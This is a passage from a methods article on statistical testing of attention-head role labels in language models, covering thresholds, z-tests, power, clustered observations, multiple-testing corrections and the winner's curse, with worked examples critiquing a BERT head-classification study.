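The pooled mean also depends on which roles the researchers include. Suppose the mean scores are 6.0 for the delimiter role, 3.0 for the syntactic role, 1.5 for the local role and 0.7 for the block role. The overall mean is 2.8, so the threshold is 3. Without the delimiter role, the mean would be 1.7 and the threshold would be 2. A syntactic head that scores 2.5 would fail the first threshold but pass the second. If padding inflated the published scores, the problem is worse, because even uniform attention could score 2.6, and the pooled mean of 2.8 would be barely above chance.

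#### Clear p-values don't support it

Pande and colleagues also support their threshold by pointing out that only 1.8% of their p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, meaning the test gave a clear result for almost every head. However, a test on a large sample gives clear results at almost any threshold.

Suppose a head's score has a standard deviation of 2 across 1,000 sequences. The standard error of its mean is then 2 / √1,000 = 0.063. With a threshold of 3, the p-value falls between 0.05 and 0.95 only if the head's average is within 1.645 standard errors of the threshold, which is the range from 2.90 to 3.10. If heads' averages are spread evenly between 0 and 10, about 2% of them will fall in that range. The percentage is the same for a threshold of 2, 5 or 7.

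| Sequences | Width of the unclear range | Share of heads with an unclear p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.47 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.66 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.7% |

The published figure of 1.8% is close to what this simple model predicts for 1,000 sequences. The figure would support a threshold of 3 only if other thresholds gave many more unclear results, for example because a large group of heads averaged about 2. The paper reports the figure only for a threshold of 3.

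The discussion of the threshold also contains a slip, stating that a large threshold would lead to the null hypothesis "being rejected for most heads" and so to fewer roles. The null hypothesis is that the mean score is at or below the threshold, so raising the threshold means the test rejects it for fewer heads, and fewer heads get a role. Elsewhere the paper correctly describes a higher threshold as a stricter rule.

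A threshold of 3 may still be reasonable, since it is easy to understand and a head that exceeds it under the correct formula does favour its target. But the proportions of heads with each role are for a threshold of 3, and a reader can't tell how different they would be at 2 or 4.

### When two detectors pick different heads

The choice of score, as well as the threshold, affects which heads get a label. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, looked for retrieval heads in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the same cut-off as the original study, 0.1, but a different score. Bayram's score measures how often a head's largest attention weight falls on a hidden passphrase just before the model answers, regardless of which token the model writes.

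Bayram tested whether retrieval heads have larger or smaller query weights (the learned numbers that turn a token's vector into a query) than other heads. The table gives the difference in standard deviations. Bayram also repeated the analysis with a stricter detector, which measures attention from the answer's tokens back to the passphrase.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that both detectors pick | 22% | 47% |
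| Difference, largest-weight detector | −0.58 | +0.28 |
| Difference, stricter detector | −0.62 | +0.45 |
| Difference over cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.3 | −0.56 to −0.47 | +0.22 to +0.55 |

The overlap is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. Each list for Qwen has about 59 heads, so an overlap of 22% means that about 21 heads are on both. Two random lists of that length would share about four, since the model has 784 heads. The detectors therefore agree more than chance would predict, but whether a particular head is classed as a retrieval head often depends on which detector is used.

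The main conclusion was more stable. The difference stayed negative in Qwen and positive in OLMo with both detectors and at every cut-off tested, although its size in OLMo more than doubled across the cut-offs. Bayram argues that the low overlap strengthens the finding because different sets of heads lead to the same result. This argument is only partly convincing, since the 21 shared heads could produce the negative difference in both lists. Testing only the heads that a single detector picked would show whether the result depends on the shared heads.

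Another conclusion did depend on the detector. In a Mistral model, Bayram disabled part of the positional information in half of the retrieval heads and, as a control, in other heads from the same layers. With the largest-weight detector, the control reduced accuracy to 58.5%, so the effect did not seem specific to retrieval heads. With the stricter detector, control accuracy stayed at 100%. These were single runs, but they show that a study's other conclusions can depend on the detector even when the sign of one result does not.

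### Fixing the bar in advance

Fixing the threshold in advance stops a researcher from adjusting it to fit the scores, but the claim must also be able to fail the test. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* set four thresholds before analysing a small transformer that checks whether brackets match. Each threshold applies to a comparison between the model and a detailed description of how it works.

| What the description must match | Threshold | Result on the original model |
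|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Average divergence below 0.0001 | Missed, at 1.74 times the threshold |
| The model's weights | Largest mean squared error below 0.001 | Passed automatically |
| The effect of replacing a component's output | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed automatically |
| The effect of removing a component | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed automatically |

The description was built from the trained model's weights, so it was certain to match them. The correlations were also certain to be high, because the method for predicting each effect is mathematically equivalent to measuring it. The paper acknowledges this and treats only the output test as substantive for the original model. It also applied the description to separately trained copies of the network, where the tests could fail and did, with correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69.

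A ratio can also fall below a fixed threshold only because its denominator is large. Bayram tested whether disabling some positional information in retrieval heads harms retrieval more than it harms language modelling in general. The test divided the percentage rise in perplexity by the percentage fall in retrieval accuracy, and a ratio below 0.33 would count as specific to retrieval. Bayram chose this threshold before seeing the perplexity results and describes it as a personal convention. In OLMo, perplexity rose by 0.9% and accuracy fell by 11.5%, a ratio of 0.08. In Qwen, perplexity rose by 10%, and the ratio stayed below 0.33 only because accuracy fell by about 69%. Bayram therefore describes the effect in Qwen as mainly, rather than specifically, about retrieval. The paper reports the raw figures, so readers can apply a different standard.

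### Setting a threshold and reporting a range

A sound procedure is to choose the threshold on one set of data, test the claim on another, and then show how the result changes with the threshold. The data should be split by sampling unit, so that passages from one article don't end up in both sets.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 sequences, each from a different article, and wants to test whether a head attends from verbs to their subjects. The researcher picks 300 at random to set the threshold. On these, the best fixed-distance rule has a mean sieve bias of 1.7. The head's mean must be higher than 1.7 to show more than a positional pattern, and the researcher also decides that the role requires at least twice an even share of attention. A mean above 2 meets both conditions, so the threshold is 2. Before looking at the other 700 sequences, the researcher records this choice and a plan to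 report the results for thresholds from 1.5 to 3.

On the 700 test sequences, the head's mean score is 2.6 with a standard deviation of 3. The standard error is 3 / √700 = 0.113, which gives these one-tailed p-values:

| Threshold | p-value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Below 0.001 | The mean is above the threshold |
| **2.0 (fixed in advance)** | **Below 0.001** | **The mean is above the threshold** |
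| 2.5 | 0.19 | Unclear |
| 3.0 | Above 0.999 | No evidence that the mean is above the threshold |

The head has the role by the standard set in advance, but not by Pande and colleagues' standard of 3. Readers who prefer another threshold can compare it with the mean minus 1.645 standard errors, which is 2.41. The head passes at any threshold below that.

A study of many heads can similarly report how many pass at each threshold and whether the main conclusion holds, as Bayram did for cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.3. If the conclusion changes within the range, the threshold belongs in the claim. For example, "12 heads give subjects more than twice an even share of attention" is clearer than "the model has 12 subject heads".

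## Testing one head: the calculation, sample size and skewed scores

The p-values for the 700 test sequences came from a z-test, which measures how many standard errors separate a sample mean from a threshold. Pande and colleagues used the same test, with the null hypothesis that the population's mean score is at most 3.

### The calculation

Suppose a researcher scores one head on 400 independently drawn sequences. The mean is 3.30 and the standard deviation, s, is 2.4.

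| Step | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | s / √N | 2.4 / 20 = 0.12 |
| z | (mean − 3) / standard error | 0.30 / 0.12 = 2.5 |
| p-value | Area under the normal curve above z | 0.006 |
| 95% confidence interval | mean ± 1.96 × standard error | 3.06 to 3.54 |

As in the coin-toss example, the calculation assumes the highest value that the null hypothesis allows, here a mean of exactly 3.

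The z-test uses a normal curve because, by the central limit theorem, the means of large samples follow one even if the individual scores do not. Pande and colleagues say they used z because the population's variance is unknown. Strictly, that is a reason to use a t-test, which allows for error in the estimated standard deviation, s. At the 5% level, the t-test requires a value of 1.729 with 20 sequences, compared with 1.645 for the z-test. With 1,000 sequences it requires 1.646, so the choice makes no practical difference.

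*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that a test and a confidence interval contain the same information. The levels have to match, however, and a one-tailed test at the 5% level corresponds to the lower end of a 90% interval. If the sample mean had been 3.20, the p-value would be 0.048 and the 90% interval would start just above 3, but the 95% interval would start at 2.96. A reader who saw only the 95% interval might think the head had failed the test.

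### A significant difference can be tiny

As the earlier check of the threshold of 3 showed, a test on 1,000 sequences is unclear only if the sample mean is within about 0.05 standard deviations of the threshold. A large sample can therefore detect a difference too small to matter. The table shows a head with a mean of 3.05 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Sequences | Standard error | p-value | 95% interval |
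|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.40 | 2.66 to 3.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.21 | 2.93 to 3.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 3.01 to 3.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | Below 0.000001 | 3.04 to 3.06 |

With 10,000 sequences, this head has the same p-value as the earlier head with a mean of 3.30. The intervals show that the earlier head may exceed the threshold by as much as 0.54, while this one exceeds it by less than 0.1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error in parentheses after every mean, for example 3.30 (0.12), so that readers can calculate an interval.

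The problem is worse when the null hypothesis is that there is no difference. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) tests whether one attention head in CLIP, a model that links images and text, responds to animals. Its null hypothesis is that the head's activations have the same distribution for images with and without animals. Some difference almost certainly exists, if only because animal photographs contain more grass, so a large enough sample would reject this hypothesis for nearly any head. A threshold such as 3 avoids this by including a minimum effect size in the claim.

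An effect size measures a difference in a way that doesn't grow with the sample size. A common one is Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation. It is 0.30 / 2.4 = 0.125 for the first head and 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 for the second. For sieve bias, the interval is usually easier to interpret, because the score can already be read as a multiple of an even share of attention.

A very large effect size doesn't establish a head's role either. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) looked for heads in the language model GPT-2 small that detect whether a token has appeared before. Four candidate heads differed from the other 140 by a Cohen's d of over 12. But further controls showed that one of the four attended strongly to all the earlier text, whether or not it contained a repeat.

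### A head that passes because of 10% of its inputs

Head A, from the earlier comparison of summaries, scores 25 on 10% of sentences and 1 on the rest. Its mean is 3.4 and its standard deviation is 24 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 7.2. If a sample of 1,000 sentences matches these proportions exactly, the standard error is 0.228, z is 0.4 / 0.228 = 1.76 and the p-value is 0.04. The head passes the test of whether its mean is above 3, but it would fail a test of the claim that more than 90% of sentences score above 3.

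Pande and colleagues present hypothesis testing as a remedy for skewed scores. The test guards against a sample mean that is high by chance, but not against a population mean that is high because of a few inputs, as it is for head A.

Skew has little effect on the accuracy of the p-value in a sample this large. In *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, Fagerland (2012) simulated comparisons between two heavily skewed groups with equal means and medians and 1,000 observations each. The t-test wrongly found a difference about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate. But comparing two groups is easier than testing one head against a fixed threshold, because similar skew in the two groups partly cancels out.

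If one sentence in 12 scored 25, head A's true mean would be exactly 3. With 1,000 sentences, a z-test for a mean above 3 would then give a false positive about 4% of the time, and a test for a mean below 3 would do so about 7% of the time. The rates differ because a sample with few high scores has both a low mean and a small standard deviation, so it looks more precise than it is.

Small samples make this much worse. If a researcher tests the original head A on 20 sentences, there is a 12% chance that none of them scores 25. The sample mean is then 1, the standard deviation is 0, and the confidence interval runs from 1 to 1.

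Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calls the common rule that 30 observations are enough, unless the data are too skewed, "imprecise and inadequate". In one of his examples, the sample mean is as skewed as head A's would be with 16 sentences. A correct 90% interval in that example extends 1.13 standard errors below the mean and 2.75 above it, but the usual formula gives 1.64 on each side. So when scores have a long upper tail, researchers using the usual test will declare a role somewhat too rarely and rule one out too often.

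### Other tests and what they claim

Researchers who notice skew often switch to a different test, and some of these tests address a different claim.

The bootstrap still tests a claim about the mean. From a sample of 1,000 scores, the researcher draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates their mean. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these means forms a percentile interval. For a one-tailed test at the 5% level, the researcher checks whether the 5th percentile is above 3. For head A it is about 3.04, close to the 3.03 from the formula, so the head still passes. With small samples, however, Hesterberg shows that percentile intervals are too narrow. The bootstrap t, which recalculates the standard error in each resample, handles skew better.

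A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores. Trimming 10% from each end of head A's sample removes every score of 25, and the mean of the rest is 1. The claim then covers only the inputs with the middle 80% of scores. Trimming is sensible if the extreme scores are errors, such as parser failures, but it would make the researcher miss a head that does its job only in questions. The result can also depend on how much the researcher trims. With 1% removed from each end, head A's trimmed mean is 3.2.

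The sign test counts the inputs that score above 3 and tests whether more than half of the population scores above 3, which would put the median above 3. It ignores how far above 3 the scores are, so extreme scores have no extra influence. The test of 16 hits in 20 sequences used the same calculation.

The table applies each method to head A and to head C, which scores 4 on 60% of sentences and 1 on the rest. Each sample has 1,000 sentences and matches its population exactly.

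| Method | Claim | Head A | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-test | The mean is above 3 | Passes | Fails (mean 2.8) |
| Bootstrap | The mean is above 3 | Passes | Fails |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | The mean of the middle 80% is above 3 | Fails (1.0) | Fails (2.9) |
| Sign test | More than half of inputs score above 3 | Fails (10%) | Passes (60%) |
| Test of a 90% share | More than 90% of inputs score above 3 | Fails | Fails |

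None of these methods is more correct than the others, but a researcher who tries several and reports the one that passes has chosen the claim after seeing the data. Fagerland's simulations also show that changing the test can easily change the question. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, a popular rank-based test, found a difference in 99% of comparisons for one type of distribution, even though the means and medians were equal. The test detected a 10% difference in standard deviations, which made a random value from one group slightly more likely to be smaller than a random value from the other.

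### How many inputs a share claim needs

Suppose the claim is that a head does its job on more than 90% of inputs, and it succeeds on every input in the sample. If the true share were exactly 90%, the chance of N successes in a row would be 0.9 to the power N, which first falls below 0.05 at N = 29. The table gives the smallest sample that supports a claim at the 5% level for each number of failures.

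| Claimed share | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| More than 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| More than 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1% at this level requires 299 prompts without a harmful answer. The rule of three is a useful approximation. If N inputs produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/N.

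The researcher has to fix the sample size before testing. Testing 29 inputs, finding one failure and then testing 17 more inputs gives the head two chances to pass, which raises the false positive rate.

With the smallest possible sample, 29 inputs and no failures allowed, a head that satisfies the 90% claim can easily fail the test. A head that succeeds on 95% of inputs has only a 23% chance of passing. Its chance rises to 41% with 61 inputs and up to two failures allowed.

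The usual interval formula fails for shares close to 0% or 100%. With 29 successes out of 29, the standard error is 0 and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which gives 88% to 100% here. In their simulations of 100-question tests, with true success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

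A researcher who wants to estimate a share, rather than test it against a threshold, can choose the sample size based on the precision needed. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) calculates that a 95% interval of ±10 percentage points requires 97 trials, ±5 points requires 385 and ±2 points requires 2,401. These figures assume a true share of 50%, which requires the most trials. For a share near 90%, about 140 trials are enough for ±5 points.

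### Observations from the same sequence

All these calculations assume independent observations, which attention weights from the same sequence are not. The design effect measures how much information is lost by treating them separately:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of observations per sequence and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same sequence. The effective sample size is the total number of observations divided by the design effect.

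Suppose a researcher collects 5,000 strong attention links, 100 from each of 50 sequences, and links within the same sequence have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 5,000 links carry about as much information as 460 independent ones. If 52% of the links land on the expected token and the null hypothesis is 50%, treating the links as independent gives a p-value of 0.002. The correct standard error is √10.9, or about 3.3, times as large, which raises the p-value to 0.20.

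More links from the same sequences hardly help:

| Sequences | Links per sequence | Total links | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 459 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 496 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 2,632 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

With 50 sequences and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size can never exceed 50 / 0.1 = 500.

Accounting for related observations can change a study's conclusion. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) had three language models review the same code changes. In its pilot data, pooling all the reviews gave a p-value of 0.044 for the main effect. Accounting for which reviews were of the same change raised it to 0.19, and accounting for which changes came from the same repository raised it to 0.25.

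*The Granularity Gap* (2026) has a similar problem but a stronger result. It studied flattery in Google's Gemini models using 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.171, so the design effect was 5.15 and the effective sample size was about 1,700. The published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow, but the evidence for differences between model generations was still very strong in a test that compared them on the same prompts.

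#### Templates as clusters

Sentences made from the same template can be far more alike than tokens from the same passage. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of shared templates on scores, using a small language model and maths problems that fill templates with different names and numbers. When each test used 100 problems from 100 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten versions of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The 95% intervals that ignored the templates were equally wide in both cases, and in the second case they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

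Resampling whole templates in a bootstrap raised coverage to 85%, which is still too low, because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates vary. Widening the intervals with a design effect estimated from other problems worked better, giving coverage of 93% to 98% on the tests that reused templates. A researcher who plans to test a head on a few templates therefore needs either more templates or an estimate of ρ from a wider set.

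#### One number per sequence

The simplest solution is to average the scores within each sequence and run the test on the averages. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends this as the safe default. If the claim is about the average per verb rather than per sequence, Miller's clustered standard errors keep the original weighting and account for correlations within each group. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard errors were three times as large as the ordinary ones.

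For claims based on few or no failures, each sequence should count as one pass or fail. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into an exact binomial calculation, because the design effect corrects a variance and doesn't turn correlated trials into a smaller number of independent ones.

The right unit to count also depends on how general the claim is. Rizwan and colleagues trained the same small transformer three times with different random starting values. The average attention on the first token was 46%, 9% and 41%. Measuring attention on more text would make each figure more precise, but the sample size for a claim about the design, rather than about one trained copy, would still be three.

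### What a failed test means

A p-value above 0.05 means that the sample doesn't establish a mean above 3, though it may still be compatible with one. Suppose a head scores an average of 3.1 on 50 sequences, with a standard deviation of 4. The p-value is 0.43 and the 95% interval runs from 2.0 to 4.2, so the head's true mean could be well below 3 or well above it. Another head also fails the test, with an average of 1.2 on 1,000 sequences and a standard deviation of 1. Its 95% interval is 1.14 to 1.26, which is strong evidence that its true mean is below 3.

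Pande and colleagues describe every p-value above 0.05 as inconclusive, then say that heads with very high p-values are "clearly not satisfying" the role. The second description is more accurate for p-values above 0.95, because the mean would be significantly below 3 in a one-tailed test in the opposite direction. But a p-value this high rules out only the claim about the mean. Head C, for example, has a p-value above 0.999 but favours the subject in 60% of sentences.

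#### Calculating power

Power is the probability that a test will detect a role that the head really has. For the z-test at the 5% level:

power = probability that a standard normal value is below (true mean − 3) × √N / s − 1.645

For head A with 1,000 sentences, the expression is 1.76 − 1.645 = 0.11, which gives a power of about 55%. If two researchers each tested this head on their own 1,000 sentences, they would reach opposite conclusions about half the time.

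Rearranging the formula gives the sample size for 80% power, a common target:

N = [(1.645 + 0.842) × s / (true mean − 3)]²

Miller gives an equivalent formula for two-tailed comparisons between models. The table shows how strongly the answer depends on the spread of the scores.

| True mean | Sequences needed if s = 2 | Sequences needed if s = 7.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2,470 | 32,000 |
| 3.25 | 400 | 5,130 |
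| 3.5 | 100 | 1,280 |
| 4 | 25 | 320 |

Head A, with a true mean of 3.4, would need about 2,000 sentences. The smallest figures are slightly too low because they rely on the normal curve. If each sequence contributes several observations, N is the effective sample size.

The researcher has to estimate s from a pilot sample or earlier work and decide which true mean would be worth detecting. Using the mean from the finished test instead is circular, because a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 would then appear to have 50% power whatever the sample size.

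If the number of sequences is fixed, the formula gives 2.49 × s / √N as the smallest difference the test can reliably detect. With 1,000 sequences and a standard deviation of 2, this is 0.16, so the test would usually give a significant result for a head with a true mean of 3.16 or more. With this much power, a non-significant result is good evidence that the mean is not far above 3. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, by contrast, the 465 code changes were too few to reliably detect the smallest effect seen in the pilot, so a non-significant result would have been only weak evidence that the effect was absent.

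#### Evidence that a role is absent

To show that a role is absent, a researcher can set a lower threshold and test whether the score is below it. For example, if the upper end of the interval is below 1.5, the head gives subjects at most 1.5 times an even share on average. Rizwan and colleagues fixed two thresholds in advance to judge whether a new design removes attention sinks. An average below 5% of attention on the first token counts as success, above 20% as failure, and anything between as inconclusive.

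The test must also be able to find the role. Kaur calculates that if a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, a test with 520 prompts has a 59% chance of finding none. Similarly, a head that performs its role only in a rare construction may show no sign of it in several hundred ordinary sentences. In some of its experiments, *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of role claims for attention heads, counts a success rate of zero as evidence against a claim only if the experiment has passed validity checks that the researchers set in advance. Otherwise, the result counts neither for nor against the claim.

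## Testing every head in a model at once

If a head lacks a role, a single test at the 5% level will wrongly assign it that role at most 5% of the time. When a researcher tests every head in a model, the chance of at least one such error grows with the number of heads. The brain scan of the dead salmon went wrong in this way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that the usual analysis in 2009 tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some points in the fish passed the test by chance.

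Pande and colleagues tested 144 heads for four roles on four tasks, running a separate z-test at the 5% level for each combination. That makes 144 × 4 × 4 = 2,304 tests, or 2,160 if the block role is left out for the single-sentence task. They describe no correction for the number of tests.

### How many false positives to expect

If every null hypothesis is true, the expected number of false positives is the number of tests times the significance level. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests, which would produce about three false positives. For the BERT study, the expected number of false positives is 108 to 115.

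This is a worst case. It assumes that no head has any of the roles and that every head's true mean is exactly 3, the threshold. A head with a lower mean is much less likely to pass.

| True mean | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Exactly 3 | 5% |
| 1 standard error below 3 | 0.4% |
| 2 standard errors below 3 | 0.01% |

With 1,000 sequences and a standard deviation of 2, a head with a true mean of 2.87 is two standard errors below the threshold. Few heads in the study were that close. Only 1.8% of the p-values, or about 41, fell between 0.05 and 0.95, a range 3.29 standard errors wide, which gives about 13 tests per standard error. If true means are equally common on both sides of the threshold, summing the chances of passing for all heads below it gives about 0.3 expected false positives, not 110.

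The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the probability of one or more false positives in the whole study at 5% or less, regardless of how the tests are related. For 2,304 tests, the cut-off is 0.05 / 2,304, or about 0.00002, so z has to exceed 4.09 instead of 1.645. In the example with a standard deviation of 2, a head needs a sample mean of 3.26 instead of 3.10.

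At 13 tests per standard error, about 30 labels would fall between the two cut-offs and be lost. The published 1.8% doesn't cover that range, so this estimate assumes that heads are about as common just above the threshold as at it. Pande and colleagues also divide their four roles into nine narrower ones, such as attending to subjects or to objects. That increases the number of tests to 5,184 but raises the cut-off for z only to 4.27.

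Correction matters more in small samples, where more heads have unclear results. If heads' means are spread evenly between 0 and 10, about 11% of tests fall between the two cut-offs with 20 sequences, compared with about 1.5% with 1,000.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Bonferroni is stricter than a survey of many heads usually needs, because a researcher who labels 200 of them can usually tolerate a few mistakes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) sets out the steps. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank R with a limit of q × R / m, where q is the tolerated rate. They then find the largest R at which the p-value is within its limit, and conclude that every head up to that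 rank has the role.

With ten heads and q = 0.05, the limit rises by 0.005 at each rank.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Role declared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.038 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 to 10 | 0.20 or more | 0.035 to 0.050 | No | No |

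The head at rank 4 fails to meet its own limit, but the procedure still accepts it because the head at rank 5 passes. The procedure accepts five heads in total. Testing without correction would accept six, and Bonferroni, with a cut-off of 0.005, would accept two.

The procedure becomes more lenient as more heads pass. If 1,000 of the 2,304 BERT tests passed, the limit for the last would be 0.022, and only about five labels would disappear. This leniency also helps with permutation p-values, which have a minimum set by the number of shuffles. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the procedure to such p-values. With 2,304 tests, Bonferroni would require about 46,000 shuffles before any head could pass, while Benjamini–Hochberg would require only about 460 if 100 heads passed together.

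*Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* warns that the guarantee need not hold when the tests depend on one another in arbitrary ways. Tests of attention heads are related because all the heads process the same sequences, and heads in the same layer read the same vectors. A stricter version of the procedure allows for any dependence by dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For 2,304 tests, this lowers q from 5% to 0.6%.

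#### Problems that correction leaves in place

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't set a minimum effect size. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (Ha, Anik and colleagues, 2026) tested the heads that connect frames in video-generating models for a trend during training in how narrowly each head focuses its attention. In four runs with 448 or 588 heads each, between 226 and 496 heads were significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction alone. Also requiring the focus score, which runs from 0 to 1, to rise by more than 0.1 left between 16 and 75.

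A correction also can't fix a badly chosen null hypothesis. In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) measured how much removing each of the 1,600 heads in the language model Qwen3-14B weakens its preference for the diagnosis code it wrote for a hospital record. As a control, Saha Roy repeated the measurement at points in ordinary prose where the model was not choosing a code, with a random letter as the target. Even with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%, 309 heads had a significant positive effect and 282 a significant negative one, together 37% of all heads. These heads affect the model's output everywhere, so rejecting a null hypothesis of no effect doesn't show that they are involved in choosing codes. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's effect at the control points from its effect on coding. When half of the control points served as the baseline for the other half,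 this procedure correctly found no heads.

### What the BERT study found

On average across the four tasks, 73% of BERT's heads were delimiter heads, and 9% (13 or 14 of the 144) had none of the four roles. The 73% figure depends partly on sentence length.

Delimiter heads appeared in nearly every layer but were rare in the first, and in the last three layers delimiting was often a head's only role. Syntactic heads were most common in layers 6 to 8. Pande and colleagues call heads with several roles multi-skilled. In the model for matching questions to passages, one head in layer 7 had eight of the nine narrower roles.

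On average, 71% of the syntactic heads were also local heads. To interpret that figure, we need to know what share of all heads were local. If 60% were, we would expect about 60% of the syntactic heads to be local even if the two roles were unrelated. But the syntactic and local scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.85 across heads, so the roles are clearly related.

#### Several jobs or shared tokens

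A head could have two labels because it has two functions, or because the two sieves contain the same tokens. Suppose sentences have 25 tokens, and each token has one grammatically related token, which is at most two places away 70% of the time. One head divides its attention evenly among the five tokens of the local sieve, whatever their grammatical relation, while another attends only to the related token, however far away it is.

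| Head | Mean local score | Syntactic score, related token nearby | Syntactic score, related token further away | Mean syntactic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores grammar | 5.0 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Ignores distance | 3.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Both heads pass the threshold of 3 for both roles, although each does one job. The BERT results are much like this, in that heads with the subject role overlapped with heads that attend to the next token, and heads with the object role overlapped with heads that attend to the previous one. We would expect this in English because the verb usually follows its subject and precedes its object. Pande and colleagues also explain the overlap by noting that many related tokens are close together. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the heads are multi-skilled.

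A test that controls for distance would separate the two heads in the table. The simplest version uses only related tokens more than two places apart, where one head scores 0 and the other 25. This narrows the claim to distant relations, so it could miss a head that follows grammar only over short distances. A better version compares tokens at the same distance. For example, a researcher could measure a head's average weight from nouns to the token two places back, when that token is the noun's verb and when it is not. Weights of 0.20 in both cases would suggest a purely positional head, while 0.45 and 0.10 would show that something other than distance matters. That could still be a preference for verbs in general, so the comparison should also include unrelated verbs at the same distance.

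Conditioning on the prompt can change a result substantially. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, examined ten heads that a published method would label as sources of social bias. Across answers to four different prompts, the heads' score correlated at −0.76 with answer length, which suggested that the score merely tracked length. Within individual prompts, the correlation ranged from −0.68 to +0.22, so much of the overall relationship came from differences between the prompts.

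Some heads are labeled both delimiter and syntactic because they attend both to delimiters and to grammatically related words. Shared tokens can't explain this overlap, because delimiters have no grammatical relations. But Clark and colleagues suspect that attending to the separator is a way of doing nothing. If so, a head with both labels may have only a syntactic function and attend to the separator when that function doesn't apply.

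### Why the best head looks better than it is

Researchers often test every head and report the one with the highest score. Suppose all 144 heads in a model have a true mean of 3, and a researcher scores each on 100 sequences with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 0.2. If the heads' errors are independent, the highest of the 144 sample means will be about 3.5 on average, which would give a p-value of about 0.004 if that head were the only one tested. On 100 new sequences, the same head would score 3 on average and pass the test only 5% of the time.

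Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which reviews remedies for it in randomised experiments, describes sample splitting as a general solution. The researcher chooses the winner on one part of the data and estimates its value on the other. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows that splitting entirely removes the selection bias in scores calculated only on cases that pass a filter, but makes each estimate less precise. Halving the number of sequences makes the margin of error 1.4 times as wide.

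Splitting is not always the best way to find a head. Suppose one head has a true mean of 3.6, the other 143 have a true mean of 3, and the researcher has 200 sequences.

| Method | Chance of declaring the role for the right head |
|---|---|
| Choose the best head on 100 sequences, test it on the other 100 | 58% |
| Test all 144 heads on 200 sequences with the Bonferroni correction | 80% |

Splitting the data does worse because the right head ranks highest in the first half only 63% of the time. However, it gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen head's mean, whereas estimates for heads that narrowly pass a Bonferroni test tend to be inflated. It also works when nobody can count the tests, for example after a researcher has browsed hundreds of attention maps.

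Cross-fitting recovers some of the precision lost by splitting the data by swapping the roles of the two halves and averaging the results. But if the halves select different heads, the average describes the selection method rather than any one head.

A new model can also serve as the second sample. Ha and colleagues finalized their selection rule after seeing the results for a 760-million-parameter model, so they count those results as part of developing the rule. They applied the rule unchanged to a 1.03-billion-parameter model as the confirmatory test.

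#### Comparing the best head with the best shuffled head

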